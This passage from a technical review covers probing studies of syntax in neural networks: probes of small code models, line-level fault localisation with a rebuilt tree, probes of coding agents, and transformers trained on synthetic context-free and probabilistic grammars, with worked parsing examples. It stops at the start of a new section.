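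### Small models trained on code tasks

*DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) applied the AST-Probe's idea of predicting a tree as three lists to four much smaller models, none of them transformers. AST-NN and FuncGNN detect code clones, which are identical or very similar pieces of code. SummarizationTF and CodeSumDRL describe code in English. None of the four writes code, so the relevant behaviour is how well they do these tasks.

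All four models receive a structure as input. FuncGNN takes a control-flow graph, which shows the order in which statements can run, and the others take an AST or pieces of one. The probe therefore tests whether a model's vectors retain a structure it was given, whereas CodeBERT has to work out the tree from the tokens.

Majdinasab and colleagues changed the lists, because the AST-Probe's would be too long for such small vectors. For each node, theirs hold its position (counted level by level from the root), the positions of its children, and a number for its label. When the scores came out low, they tried an easier version for three of the models, which asks only whether a node has any children and what its label is. These are the probe's accuracies in per cent:

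| Model | Position | Children or edges | Label | Any children? | Label, easier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST-NN (C) | 8.65 | 8.63 | 8.65 | 99.17 | 62.11 |
| AST-NN (Java) | 8.33 | 8.09 | 8.65 | 97.50 | 61.25 |
| SummarizationTF | 13.83 | 14.79 | 14.79 | 73.64 | 60.97 |
| CodeSumDRL | 41.60 | 33.92 | 28.08 | 43.21 | 32.03 |
| FuncGNN | 43.36 | 98.51 | 39.26 | – | – |

They conclude that none of the four models encodes the full syntax and that none needs to, since all do well on their benchmarks. The probe recovers the edges of control-flow graphs almost perfectly from FuncGNN, which fits the model's task of learning to estimate how many edits would turn one such graph into another.

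The low scores probably reflect the probe more than the models. In the paper's algorithm for AST-NN, the list of positions is 1, 2, 3 and so on, one number for each statement. A probe could write that list without looking at the network, yet the AST-NN probe scored 8.65 per cent. The scores for three very different lists are also almost identical, which suggests that the training failed. In the easier version, CodeSumDRL's probe scored 43.21 per cent on a yes-or-no question, worse than always giving the more common answer.

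The high scores are hard to interpret without a baseline from untrained models. FuncGNN computes each node's vector by passing information along the edges of its input, so those edges might be just as recoverable before any training. Majdinasab and colleagues compare the vectors of trained and untrained models for similarity, but report no probe accuracies for the untrained ones.

They also made the models larger without changing their design. When they doubled the probed layer of CodeSumDRL from 512 to 1,024, the probe's accuracy rose from 41.60 to 50.41 per cent on positions and from 33.92 to 42.75 per cent on children. They write that the larger models improved little on their original tasks, though they don't give those scores. If so, CodeSumDRL is a small-scale example of Agarwal and colleagues' finding across models that a model whose syntax tree is easier to recover doesn't necessarily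 perform better.

### Locating faulty lines with a rebuilt tree

*CoHalLo* uses the AST-Probe to find hallucinations, defined here as code that looks normal and may run but does not do what the user asked. The researchers gave 500 programming problems to six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and collected five answers from each. Twenty annotators checked the 15,000 programs and marked the faulty lines in 6,683 of them.

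The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a code model to tell faulty programs from correct ones. The study tried CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5, and GraphCodeBERT did best, with an F1 of 0.862.
2. Fit the AST-Probe to this detector's hidden states and rebuild the tree of each program.
3. Compare the rebuilt tree with the real one and rank the program's lines by the result.

The reasoning is that fine-tuning strengthens the syntactic features the detector needs and suppresses the others, so the constructs the probe can still recover should be the ones the detector uses.

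In the third step, every predicted construct that also appears in the real tree gives one point to each of its tokens, or 1.5 points if it is a control-flow construct such as an `if` statement. A line's score is the sum over its tokens. A line therefore rises in the ranking when the probe gets it right, although the paper's conclusion describes the method as finding places where the model's understanding is biased. Suppose the probe perfectly recovers the tree of `maximum`, the example function from the AST-Probe paper. The scores are then:

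| Line | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `def maximum(a, b):` | 8 | 13 |
| `if a > b:` | 5 | 20.5 |
| `return a` | 2 | 11 |
| `return b` | 2 | 6 |

Long and deeply nested lines rank highest. Swapping `a` and `b` in the two return statements makes the function return the smaller number, but the tree keeps its shape, so the scores stay the same and the two faulty lines still rank at the bottom. The method can find faults only to the extent that the probe's errors are related to them, and the paper does not report how accurately the probe rebuilds the trees.

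With GraphCodeBERT, the top-ranked line was faulty in 42.5 per cent of the test programs, and at least one of the top five was faulty in 73.6 per cent. According to the abstract, the method outperforms baselines, but the paper gives results only for CoHalLo with its four detectors. It gives none for ranking lines by length, or for applying the same scoring rule to the real tree alone. The latter would show whether the hidden states contribute anything.

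The differences between the detectors are small. All the scores are multiples of 1/174, so the test set probably had 174 programs. The top-ranked line was faulty in 74 of these for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, 72 for UniXcoder and 66 for CodeT5. The detectors also read code that other models wrote, so even a convincing result would not show whether having a syntax tree inside a model helps it avoid faults when writing code, only that it helps a model find them.

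### Whether a program parses

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, probed two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on code the models wrote themselves. The models ran as coding agents, which read files, edit them and run tests over many steps. They made 22,714 attempts at 1,231 tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. After every edit, the researchers checked whether the program parsed or compiled, whether it passed its tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether any test that had passed now failed. They trained a linear classifier for each property on hidden states from five layers.

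All four properties have yes-or-no answers, so none of them describes a full syntax tree. A classifier can detect broken programs without identifying which operands belong to which operator in a valid one.

The score is AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the best layers for two of the properties:

| Property | Verified, Laguna | Verified, Qwen | Pro, Laguna | Pro, Qwen |
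|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Passes its tests | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The simpler property is harder to detect on Verified. Silva and colleagues attribute this to the small number of failures to learn from, since more than 92 per cent of the program versions there parse. On Pro, only 52 to 57 per cent parse or compile.

The better scores on Pro may have little to do with syntax. The first layer reaches 0.76 for Laguna and 0.73 for Qwen, close to the best layers. Compilation classifiers trained on one benchmark and tested on the other scored between 0.45 and 0.56, about the level of guessing, while the classifiers for passing tests still reached up to 0.78. Pro covers several programming languages, and the share of versions that compile probably varies with the language and the project. A classifier could learn those differences from the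 surface of the text. Before an agent's first edit, the label also describes the repository as the agent found it. A program with correct syntax can also fail to compile, for instance because of a type error.

As a control, Silva and colleagues retrained the classifiers on randomly shuffled labels, and the classifiers scored 0.50. This is a weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's control task, where a probe can succeed by memorising. Nothing learned from shuffled labels carries over to new tasks, so a classifier of any size would score 0.50. A more informative baseline would use only the text in the agent's context, which often includes error messages from its own test runs.

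The hidden states also contain some information about edits that the agent has not yet made. For Laguna, probes predicted whether the current program would pass the tests with an AUC of about 0.77 on Verified and 0.82 on Pro. For the program 25 steps later, the AUC was about 0.55 on Verified and 0.65 on Pro. Task difficulty could explain part of this, since an agent that is failing now will probably still be failing later. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the agent uses this information, and leave that test to future work.

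### What a comparison for code would need

There seems to be no equivalent for code of Agarwal and colleagues' English study, and none of its 32 models specialises in code. Silva and colleagues' review of earlier work lists tree probes for code and probes for the correctness of generated functions, but no comparison of probe scores with output across many models.

Current models make few syntax errors, at least in Python, as the 92 per cent on Verified shows. If a study fitted the AST-Probe to a few dozen code models and counted how many of each model's programs parsed, the models would have nearly the same scores, leaving little variation for the probe results to predict.

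BLiMP tests language models on pairs of nearly identical English sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and similar pairs could be built for code. For example, one could check whether a model assigns a higher probability to `f(a[i])` than to `f(a[i)]`. The correct closing bracket depends on the most recent bracket still open, much as an English verb's form depends on its subject. A program could generate any number of such pairs at any nesting depth, and a parser could confirm which version is valid. One could then check, pair by pair, whether the model prefers the valid version when the probe recovers the construct and fails to when the probe does not.

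Generated code can be syntactically valid even if the model has part of the syntax tree wrong. A model that groups the sum first in `a + b * c` can still write a valid expression, so a test of precedence would have to check the value the model gives for it.

One could also follow a single model through training. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics* (2023) describes a transformer trained on programs that move through a grid. A probe of its hidden states recovered the intermediate states of the grid more accurately as training went on. The same approach could track how much of the tree a probe recovers alongside the share of valid pairs, without the differences in architecture that complicate the English comparison. However, almost everything about a model improves during training, so the two would probably rise together even if they were unrelated. A control probe without syntax,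 like the one based on GloVe, would help show whether they are related.

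## Transformers trained from scratch on synthetic context-free grammars

CodeBERT learned from real code, which contains variable names, idioms and library calls as well as syntax, so it is hard to tell which of these a probe of its hidden states detects. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, isolated syntax by inventing context-free grammars, generating billions of tokens from them, and training transformers from scratch on these strings. They then tested whether a probe could recover the grammars' non-terminals, which never appear in the strings, from the hidden states.

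### A grammar in levels

In their main grammars, every symbol belongs to one level and expands only into symbols of the next level down. Here is a miniature grammar with the same design:

```
S → A B | B A
A → P Q
B → Q P
P → 1 2 | 1 2 1
Q → 1 1 | 2 1
```

The start symbol S is level 1, A and B are level 2, P and Q are level 3, and the tokens 1 and 2 are level 4. One derivation runs like this:

```
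S  →  A B  →  P Q Q P  →  1 2 · 1 1 · 2 1 · 1 2
```

The network receives only `1 2 1 1 2 1 1 2`, without the dots. After the first three tokens, `1 2 1`, a reader can't tell whether P has ended after two tokens or covers all three. The fourth token fits both readings. The fifth rules out a three-token P, because the next Q would then have to be `1 2`, which no rule allows. The string is locally ambiguous, because a short stretch of it fits several trees, but the whole string has only one. The same is true of all 32 strings this grammar generates.

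Allen-Zhu and Li's main family, cfg3, has seven levels. Its five hard grammars, in order of difficulty, are cfg3b, cfg3i, cfg3h, cfg3g and cfg3f. Each has a vocabulary of three tokens, and three symbols at every level between the root and the tokens. Every rule produces two or three symbols, so the longest possible string has 3⁶ = 729 tokens. The generator chooses among a symbol's rules with equal probability. In cfg3f, the median length is 247 tokens, and 5% of strings are longer than 364.

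The number of rules per symbol rises from two in cfg3b to three or four in cfg3f, and with so few symbols most short stretches fit many rules. For example, the symbols 7, 8 and 9 in cfg3f stand directly above the tokens, and their rules include

```
7 → 2 2 1
8 → 3 3 1 | 1 2
9 → 3 3 | 1 1
```

The stretch `3 3 1 1 2` may therefore be two 8s, or two 9s followed by the beginning of a 7. English is much easier in this respect. Allen-Zhu and Li extracted a grammar of word classes from the Penn Treebank. Its sentences average 28 tokens, and two neighbouring word classes often determine their parent. A GPT-2 with 135,000 parameters generated valid strings from this grammar about 95 per cent of the time, while models much smaller than GPT-2-small could not learn cfg3f.

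### The models

GPT-2-small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and 768-dimensional hidden states. In this study it had 86 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li trained it to predict the next token on 4.9 billion tokens of newly generated strings. The grammar cfg3f generates more than 10⁸⁰ strings, so the model was very unlikely to have seen a test string during training. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, so there is no estimate of how much the results vary between runs.

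They also trained four variants that differ in how attention uses position. The original GPT-2 adds a vector for each absolute position to the input embeddings. Two variants instead use the relative distance between tokens, one through learned relative positions and the other through rotary embeddings, which many later language models use. In the "position-only" variant, the attention weights depend only on relative distance, so every string of the same length gets the same weights. In the "uniform" variant, each of the eight heads averages a fixed number of previous tokens (1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255), and training does not change this.

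Given the first 50 tokens of a new string, the models usually completed it correctly. Their next-token probabilities were also close to the true ones, which can be computed from the grammar. On cfg3f, the average divergence from the true probabilities was 0.00455 for the original GPT-2, 0.00043 with relative positions and 0.00112 with uniform attention, where the attention weights never change. Zero would be a perfect match, so the original GPT-2 did worst of the three.

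### Predicting every token's ancestors

Because the grammar has levels, every token has exactly one ancestor at each level. For the example string, the ancestors are:

```
position   1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
token      1 2 1 1 2 1 1 2
level 3    P P Q Q Q Q P P
level 2    A A A A B B B B
```

The probe has to predict these rows. They do not fully determine the tree, because the four Qs in the middle belong to two separate constituents. A second probe predicts, for each token and level, whether a constituent ends there. At level 3, constituents end at positions 2, 4, 6 and 8, and at level 2 they end at 4 and 8. The two sets of labels together give the complete tree.

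Tree distance reflects where constituents end but not which nonterminals they are. In a tree with levels, the distance between two neighbouring tokens is 2, plus 2 more for each level below the root at which a constituent ends between them. In the miniature grammar, the distance is therefore 2 between positions 1 and 2, 4 between positions 2 and 3, and 6 between positions 4 and 5. All eight-token strings of this grammar have trees of the same shape, so a distance probe could score perfectly on them from position alone. Unlike an ancestor probe, it would not need to distinguish P Q Q P from Q P P Q.

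The ancestor probe is a linear classifier, so it succeeds if flat boundaries separate the symbols of a level. The method only works for grammars with levels. In a Python AST, an assignment can be 3 or 30 edges below the root, so "the ancestor at level 4" has no stable meaning.

In a left-to-right model, the hidden state of the first 1 cannot reveal whether it begins a P or a Q. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore let the probe draw on the hidden states of the entire string:

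$$G_i(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{16} \sum_{k} w_{r,i\to k}\, f_r\big(E_k(x)\big)$$

Here $E_k(x)$ is the hidden state of token $k$ in the last layer, and each $f_r$ is a linear map that turns it into one score per non-terminal. The result $G_i(x)$ contains the scores for token $i$. The weight $w_{r,i\to k}$ determines how much token $k$ contributes to the prediction for token $i$, and it comes from learned vectors $P$ for the positions:

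$$w_{r,i\to k} = \frac{\exp \langle P_{i,r}, P_{k,r}\rangle}{\sum_{k'} \exp \langle P_{i,r}, P_{k',r}\rangle}$$

These weights depend on the positions $i$ and $k$ but not on the tokens, so the probe remains linear in the hidden states and cannot search a particular string for the end of a constituent.

The probe is still large. With 1,024 numbers for every position and every $r$, as the formula implies, the position vectors alone have about 8 million parameters, some 85 times as many as the AST-Probe's matrix. Training used 1.8 million strings, always new ones, so the probe can't have memorised them, but the untrained baseline is still essential for a probe this large.

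### Accuracy by level

The table gives the share of cfg3f tokens for which the probe found the right ancestor. Level 6 is just above the tokens and level 2 just below the root. DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT, is a masked model that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on the same grammars. The untrained network is the relative-position variant with random weights.

| Model (cfg3f, %) | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
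|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| Relative positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Rotary embeddings | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Position-only attention | 100 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| Uniform attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained network | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

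On cfg3b, the easiest of the five grammars, the probe scored 100 per cent at every level for all five GPT variants, compared with 56.8 to 85.0 per cent for the untrained network. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the hidden states encode the ancestors almost perfectly. This is fair for the easier grammars, but on cfg3f the probe gets one token in seven wrong at level 2 for the original GPT-2.

The untrained network does worst in the middle of the tree. A token's immediate neighbours help a good deal at level 6, and its position probably helps at level 2. Three of cfg3f's four root rules begin with the symbol 20, so guessing 20 for the first tokens of a string is right three times in four. The original GPT-2 therefore gains only 17 points over the untrained network at level 2, compared with 50 points at level 4.

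The boundary scores are even higher but much less informative. On level 2 of cfg3f, the probe was 99.7 per cent accurate on the original GPT-2 and 99.4 per cent on the untrained network. The root expands into two or three symbols, so a string of about 250 tokens has only two or three boundaries at this level, and a probe that always answered "no boundary" would be about 99 per cent accurate. Allen-Zhu and Li point out this imbalance and adjust the colours of their chart for it, but they do not report how many of the true boundaries the probe finds. The scores are more informative at lower levels. At level 5, they are 98.3 per cent for the original GPT-2 and 85.6 per cent for the untrained network.

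They do not combine the two sets of predictions into trees, so no score corresponds to the AST-Probe's constituent F1. Scoring each token also gives large constituents more weight than small ones.

Part of the shortfall on cfg3f may come from ambiguity in the grammar. Allen-Zhu and Li say that the complete string determines the ancestors with high probability, so some strings have more than one tree. For those strings, the correct answer is the tree the generator used, which no network could identify from the string alone. Ambiguity cannot explain the errors at level 5, where DeBERTa reached 99.6 per cent, but the highest achievable accuracy at the upper levels is unknown. In another family, cfg8, so many strings had several trees that probing made no sense, so Allen-Zhu and Li built a further family, cfg9, by discarding any grammar for which a few sample strings turned out to be ambiguous.

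### Where the information sits

The full probe can use evidence from anywhere in the string. To locate the information, Allen-Zhu and Li set almost all of the probe's weights to zero, so that its prediction for token $i$ used only that token's hidden state, or that state and its two neighbours. They scored the predicted ancestors only at constituent boundaries. This narrow probe was still accurate for the GPT models, so the hidden state at or next to a constituent's last token contains the constituent's nonterminal label.

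The neighbours matter because the network may need the next token to identify a boundary. In the example string, A ends at position 4, but after `1 2 1 1`, P could still cover three tokens, with Q only just begun. The hidden state at position 5 rules this out because the network has by then processed the 2. Allen-Zhu and Li note that scoring only at boundaries assumes that the end of the constituent is known. They therefore tested whether the narrow probe could also predict the boundaries themselves, and found that it could.

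A probe can recover the names of small constituents from lower layers, but the names of those near the root only from deeper layers. The network learns them in a similar order during training. After 2,500 steps, the probe on the original GPT-2 scored 99.5 per cent at level 6 and 84.2 at level 5, but only 68.7 at level 2, near the root, the same as on an untrained network. After 25,000 steps, the level 2 score had reached 74.4, and it was still improving late in training.

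*Unraveling Syntax* (2026), by contrast, reports that small transformers tended to learn the subgrammars of a language in parallel, without mastering the simple ones first. The two findings are compatible because the levels in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment overlapped in time, with levels 3 and 2 beginning to improve well before level 4 had finished. *Unraveling Syntax* also measures prediction errors, which can start to fall within large constituents before a probe can identify them.

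### Generative and masked training

DeBERTa had the same number of layers, heads and dimensions as GPT-2-small, but it learned to fill in masked tokens, which made up 15 per cent of each string, from the context on both sides. On cfg3f, the probe recovered the lower levels slightly better from DeBERTa than from the GPT models, but the upper levels much worse. At level 2, it scored 77.5 per cent on DeBERTa and 93.5 per cent on the GPT model with relative positions. DeBERTa also did poorly near the root with the narrow probe at boundaries.

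Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the difference comes from the task. A model can usually work out a masked token from the 20 or so tokens around it, so it rarely needs to represent a constituent that covers a hundred. A model that continues a string has to keep track of which large constituents are still open.

The gap appears only on the two hardest grammars. On cfg3b, cfg3i and cfg3h, the probe scored at least 99.2 per cent at every level of DeBERTa. Programming languages have dozens of distinct keywords and punctuation marks, and Allen-Zhu and Li say that a parser can handle a grammar like Python's without looking far ahead. Their result is therefore weak evidence that masked code models such as CodeBERT miss the upper parts of an AST. Masked training also does not rule out learning the whole tree, since Garnier-Brun, Mezard and colleagues found in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*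 that encoder-only transformers, the same type as BERT, can approximate exact inference on tree-generated sequences when trained to fill in masked tokens.

### Attention and dynamic programming

The textbook way to parse a locally ambiguous string is dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems, stores the answers and combines them to solve larger ones. Each stored answer, DP(k, j, a), is true if the symbol a can generate tokens k+1 through j. The algorithm sets DP(k, j, a) to true if the grammar has a rule a → b c and both DP(k, i, b) and DP(i, j, c) are true for some position i.

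These are the answers on the tree of `1 2 1 1 2 1 1 2`:

| Answer | Tokens | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| DP(0, 2, P) | 1 2 | P → 1 2 |
| DP(2, 4, Q) | 1 1 | Q → 1 1 |
| DP(4, 6, Q) | 2 1 | Q → 2 1 |
| DP(6, 8, P) | 1 2 | P → 1 2 |
| DP(0, 4, A) | 1 2 1 1 | DP(0, 2, P) and DP(2, 4, Q) |
| DP(4, 8, B) | 2 1 1 2 | DP(4, 6, Q) and DP(6, 8, P) |
| DP(0, 8, S) | all eight | DP(0, 4, A) and DP(4, 8, B) |

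Eight other answers are true but are not on the true tree, such as DP(0, 3, P), which parses `1 2 1` as a P. Allen-Zhu and Li call the answers on the true tree the backbone. A recovered ancestor and its boundaries give one backbone answer, so they argue that the hidden states contain what a dynamic program has to store.

The algorithm also has to combine the stored answers. The narrow probe found a constituent's name at its last token, so DP(0, 2, P) should be stored near position 2 and DP(2, 4, Q) near position 4. To derive DP(0, 4, A), the network at position 4 has to read from position 2. Likewise, position 8 has to read from position 6 to form B and from position 4 to form S. In each case, one constituent's last token attends to the last token of the constituent just before it.

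Predicting the next token requires a second set of answers, about which symbols can follow a prefix. At position 6, the network has just read a Q. If this Q completed an A, the next token could be 1 or 2, but here it begins a B, so a P must follow and the next token must be 1. To distinguish the two cases, the network at position 6 has to use information from position 4, where an A ended and a B became the expected symbol. The Q that ends at position 6 and the A that ends at position 4 are constituents at different levels.

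Allen-Zhu and Li looked for this pattern in the trained models. Attention weights depend strongly on the distance between tokens, and some heads focus on short distances and others on long ones. To remove this effect, they subtracted from each weight the average weight at the same distance:

$$B_{j\to i} = A_{j\to i} - \overline{A}_{j-i}$$

The remaining attention was high when token $i$ was the last token of a constituent, and it fell sharply one or two tokens to either side. It was higher when both tokens ended constituents, and highest when those constituents were neighbours. Different layers handled different levels of the tree. Allen-Zhu and Li regard this as strong evidence that the models "largely mimic dynamic programming". They add that the computation can be ordered in so many ways that one can hardly identify which order a network uses.

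However, a network evidently doesn't need attention between constituent boundaries to make the ancestors recoverable. In the position-only and uniform models, the attention weights are fixed and cannot depend on where constituents end, yet the probe recovers ancestors from these models as well as from the model with relative positions. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025), the journal version, describes uniform attention as "surprisingly effective" in its abstract. Attention between boundaries may still help a network predict, since the relative-position model matches the true probabilities more closely than either fixed variant.

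The probe also tests only for the true tree, so a pattern-matching network that found the tree by other means would pass too. A left-to-right dynamic program must store some answers that later turn out to be useless. After three tokens of the example, it has to keep both DP(0, 2, P) and DP(0, 3, P) because either might be right. A probe that recovered both answers from the hidden state at position 3, but only one from position 5, would be much more specific evidence of dynamic programming. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test for this, and they did not change the attention between boundaries in a trained model to see whether its completions became invalid.

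### What a transformer can represent

In their 2026 expressivity paper, Nandakumar and colleagues prove that for certain grammars there is a transformer that parses level by level and gives almost no probability to impossible next tokens. All the grammar's trees must have the same depth $d$, which excludes recursive rules such as `Expr → Expr + Term`, although shorter branches can be padded with extra symbols. All the rules for any one symbol must also have the same length.

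The miniature grammar fails the second condition because P can have two or three tokens. Without the rule P → 1 2 1 it qualifies, and the theorem then gives the size of the network. There are four quantities:

- the depth, $d = 3$
- the number of possible tree shapes, $c = 1$, since every rule now has two symbols
- the largest number of rules at any one level, $M = 3$, for P and Q together
- the longest rule, $B = 2$

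The network has $d = 3$ transformer blocks, each with $c = 1$ attention head, $M = 3$ neurons and hidden states of dimension $cd = 3$. Another $5d + 7 = 22$ feedforward layers follow, each with at most $4cBM^2 = 72$ neurons.

The blocks build the tree from the bottom. In the first block, position 2 collects tokens 1 and 2, and a small lookup table turns them into P. Position 4 does the same for Q. In the second block, position 4 reads from position 2 and the table turns P Q into A. The feedforward layers then work downwards. After `1 2 1 1`, a B must follow to complete S, a B begins with Q, and Q begins with 1 or 2, so both tokens are possible. These two passes compute the same kinds of results as the two dynamic programs in Allen-Zhu and Li's account.

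Nandakumar and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so their existence proof does not show that training finds such a network. They leave to future work how a trained network does it. The grammars generate finite languages, and a large enough network can memorise any finite language, so the theorem's contribution is a bound on the network's size.

The attention heads that Nandakumar and colleagues describe also differ from what Allen-Zhu and Li observed. Each head serves one tree shape, and because the shape fixes where every constituent ends, the head's weights depend only on position. In the trained GPT models, the attention between boundaries is what remained after Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the effect of distance. Nandakumar and colleagues write that their heads mirror the attention patterns in trained models. The heads do connect similar tokens, but they select them in a different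 way.

Their bounds don't explain the success on cfg3f either. That grammar fails the condition on rule lengths, and it would have too many tree shapes in any case. The construction needs a separate attention head for every shape, and GPT-2-small has 144 heads. A 247-token string has at least 83 symbols at level 6, each of which could have expanded into two or three tokens, so this level alone gives more than 10²⁴ shapes. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on $c$ makes their bounds loose for real corpora such as the Penn Treebank.

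The construction also stores symbols more neatly than a trained network needs to. Each tree shape has its own coordinates in the hidden state, one for each level, so information about different levels never overlaps. Nandakumar and colleagues call this an orthogonal encoding and contrast it with superposition, in which a network represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Within a level, the blocks represent different symbols as different values of the same coordinate, and only the later feedforward layers give each symbol its own neuron.

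Allen-Zhu and Li's probes cannot distinguish the two, because a linear classifier can separate symbols whether or not their directions are at right angles. The grammar cfg3f has only 15 non-terminals between the root and the tokens, and their directions would fit easily into 768 dimensions without overlap. Measuring the angles between the directions that the narrow probe learns for each symbol could show whether a trained model keeps them from overlapping, but neither paper reports these angles.

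## Probabilistic grammars and exact parsing probabilities

Some strings of the grammar cfg3f have more than one tree, but Allen-Zhu and Li could score their ancestor probe only against the tree that the generator had used. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) offers a fairer target. Each rule has a probability, and the probabilities of the rules that expand the same symbol add up to 1. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to build it, and the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of its trees. These probabilities determine how likely each tree is for a given string, and how likely each group of tokens is to form a constituent. A network trained on strings from a PCFG may encode this whole distribution, and a probe can test whether it does.

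### A three-token string with two trees

The expression `- x ²` can mean the negative of x² or the square of −x. If x is 3, the first reading gives −9 and the second gives 9. Here is a made-up grammar that allows both, with the probability of each rule:

```
S        → Minus Power       0.6
S        → Negative Square   0.4
Power    → Base Square       1
Negative → Minus Size        1
Base     → x   0.8  |  3   0.2
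Size     → x   0.4  |  3   0.6
Minus    → -   1
Square   → ²   1
```

A Base is a token that the ² applies to directly, and a Size is a token that forms a negative quantity with the minus sign. The grammar generates only two strings, `- x ²` and `- 3 ²`, but each has two trees. These are the trees for `- x ²`:

```
      S                          S
     / \                        / \
 Minus  Power            Negative  Square
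   |    /   \              /   \      |
   -  Base  Square      Minus  Size   ²
       |      |           |     |
       x      ²           -     x

 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48        0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
```

The string therefore has a probability of 0.64. Given the string, the tree on the left has a probability of 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.75 and the tree on the right 0.25.

Listing the trees works for three tokens, but their number can grow exponentially with the length of the string. The inside-outside algorithm gets the same results without listing them. For every non-terminal $A$ and every span from token $i$ to token $j$, it computes two numbers. The inside probability $\alpha(A,i,j)$ is the probability that $A$ generates exactly these tokens. For a single token it is the probability of the rule $A \to w_i$, and longer spans combine two shorter ones:

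$$\alpha(A,i,j) = \sum_{B,C} \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} \Pr[A \to B\,C]\; \alpha(B,i,k)\; \alpha(C,k+1,j)$$

The outside probability $\beta(A,i,j)$ is the probability that the grammar generates all the other tokens, with an $A$ filling the gap. It is 1 for the start symbol over the whole string. Every other $A$ is either the right or the left child of some symbol $B$, which gives two sums:

$$\beta(A,i,j) = \sum_{B,C} \sum_{k=1}^{i-1} \Pr[B \to C\,A]\, \alpha(C,k,i-1)\, \beta(B,k,j) + \sum_{B,C} \sum_{k=j+1}^{L} \Pr[B \to A\,C]\, \alpha(C,j+1,k)\, \beta(B,i,k)$$

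For `- x ²`, the algorithm first works upwards and then downwards:

1. The token `x` has an inside probability of 0.8 as a Base and 0.4 as a Size.
2. Negative over `- x` gets 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, and Power over `x ²` gets 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.
3. S over the whole string gets 0.6 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.64.
4. On the way down, Power has an outside probability of 0.6, because the rest of the string needs the rule S → Minus Power and a minus sign. Negative has 0.4.
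5. Base inherits 0.6 from Power, and Size inherits 0.4 from Negative.

The product of the two numbers is the probability that the grammar generates the string with this symbol over these tokens. Dividing by 0.64 gives the probability of the constituent given the string.

| Symbol | Tokens | Inside | Outside | Product | Probability given the string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus | `-` | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 |
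| Base | `x` | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Size | `x` | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Square | `²` | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Negative | `- x` | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Power | `x ²` | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| S | `- x ²` | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |

In `- 3 ²`, the trees have probabilities of 0.12 and 0.24, so the likelier reading is now the square of −3.

When the generator produces `- x ²`, it uses the left tree three times in four. A probe scored against the generator's tree can therefore group the tokens correctly at most 75 per cent of the time, and a probe that reaches 75 per cent has recovered all it can.

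A distance probe hides this kind of ambiguity. If we leave out the symbols that cover a single token, `-` and `x` are 3 edges apart in the left tree and 2 in the right tree, and the average distance is 2.75. Hewitt and Manning's objective penalises the absolute difference between true and predicted distance. The median minimises this penalty, so the best prediction is 3, the distance in the likelier tree. A probe trained on span probabilities instead has the targets 0.75 and 0.25.

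### Predicting a masked word

A network trained only to fill in masked tokens has a reason to encode some of these probabilities. Suppose the middle token is masked, as in `- ? ²`. The outside probabilities at that position are still 0.6 for Base and 0.4 for Size, because they depend only on the other tokens. The probability of `x` is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, and that of `3` is 0.36. In general,

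$$\Pr[w \mid \text{other tokens}] = \sum_A \Pr[A \to w]\; \frac{\beta(A,i,i)}{\sum_B \beta(B,i,i)}$$

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) used this formula in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* to prove that the inside-outside algorithm achieves the lowest possible loss for masked-word prediction on text from a PCFG. Their proof also covers training in which, say, 15 per cent of the words are masked at once. They add the mask to the vocabulary as a word that every single-token symbol generates 15 per cent of the time, then run the algorithm on the changed grammar.

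Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, independently found essentially the same formula and used it to calculate exactly the lowest perplexity any model could reach on text generated by a PCFG. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, and its lowest possible value is unknown for natural text. They extracted a grammar with 2.5 million rules from automatically parsed books and trained several small transformers on 7.5 million sentences generated from it. Some architectures and training objectives came much closer to the limit than others.

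The optimality proof, however, covers only a model's output, not how the model computes it. A network that added up the two trees directly would also get 0.64 for `x`, and would have the same loss as one that ran the inside-outside algorithm. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that masked training leads a network to learn the algorithm, or at least the quantities it computes, and they test this with probes.

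### A transformer that runs the algorithm

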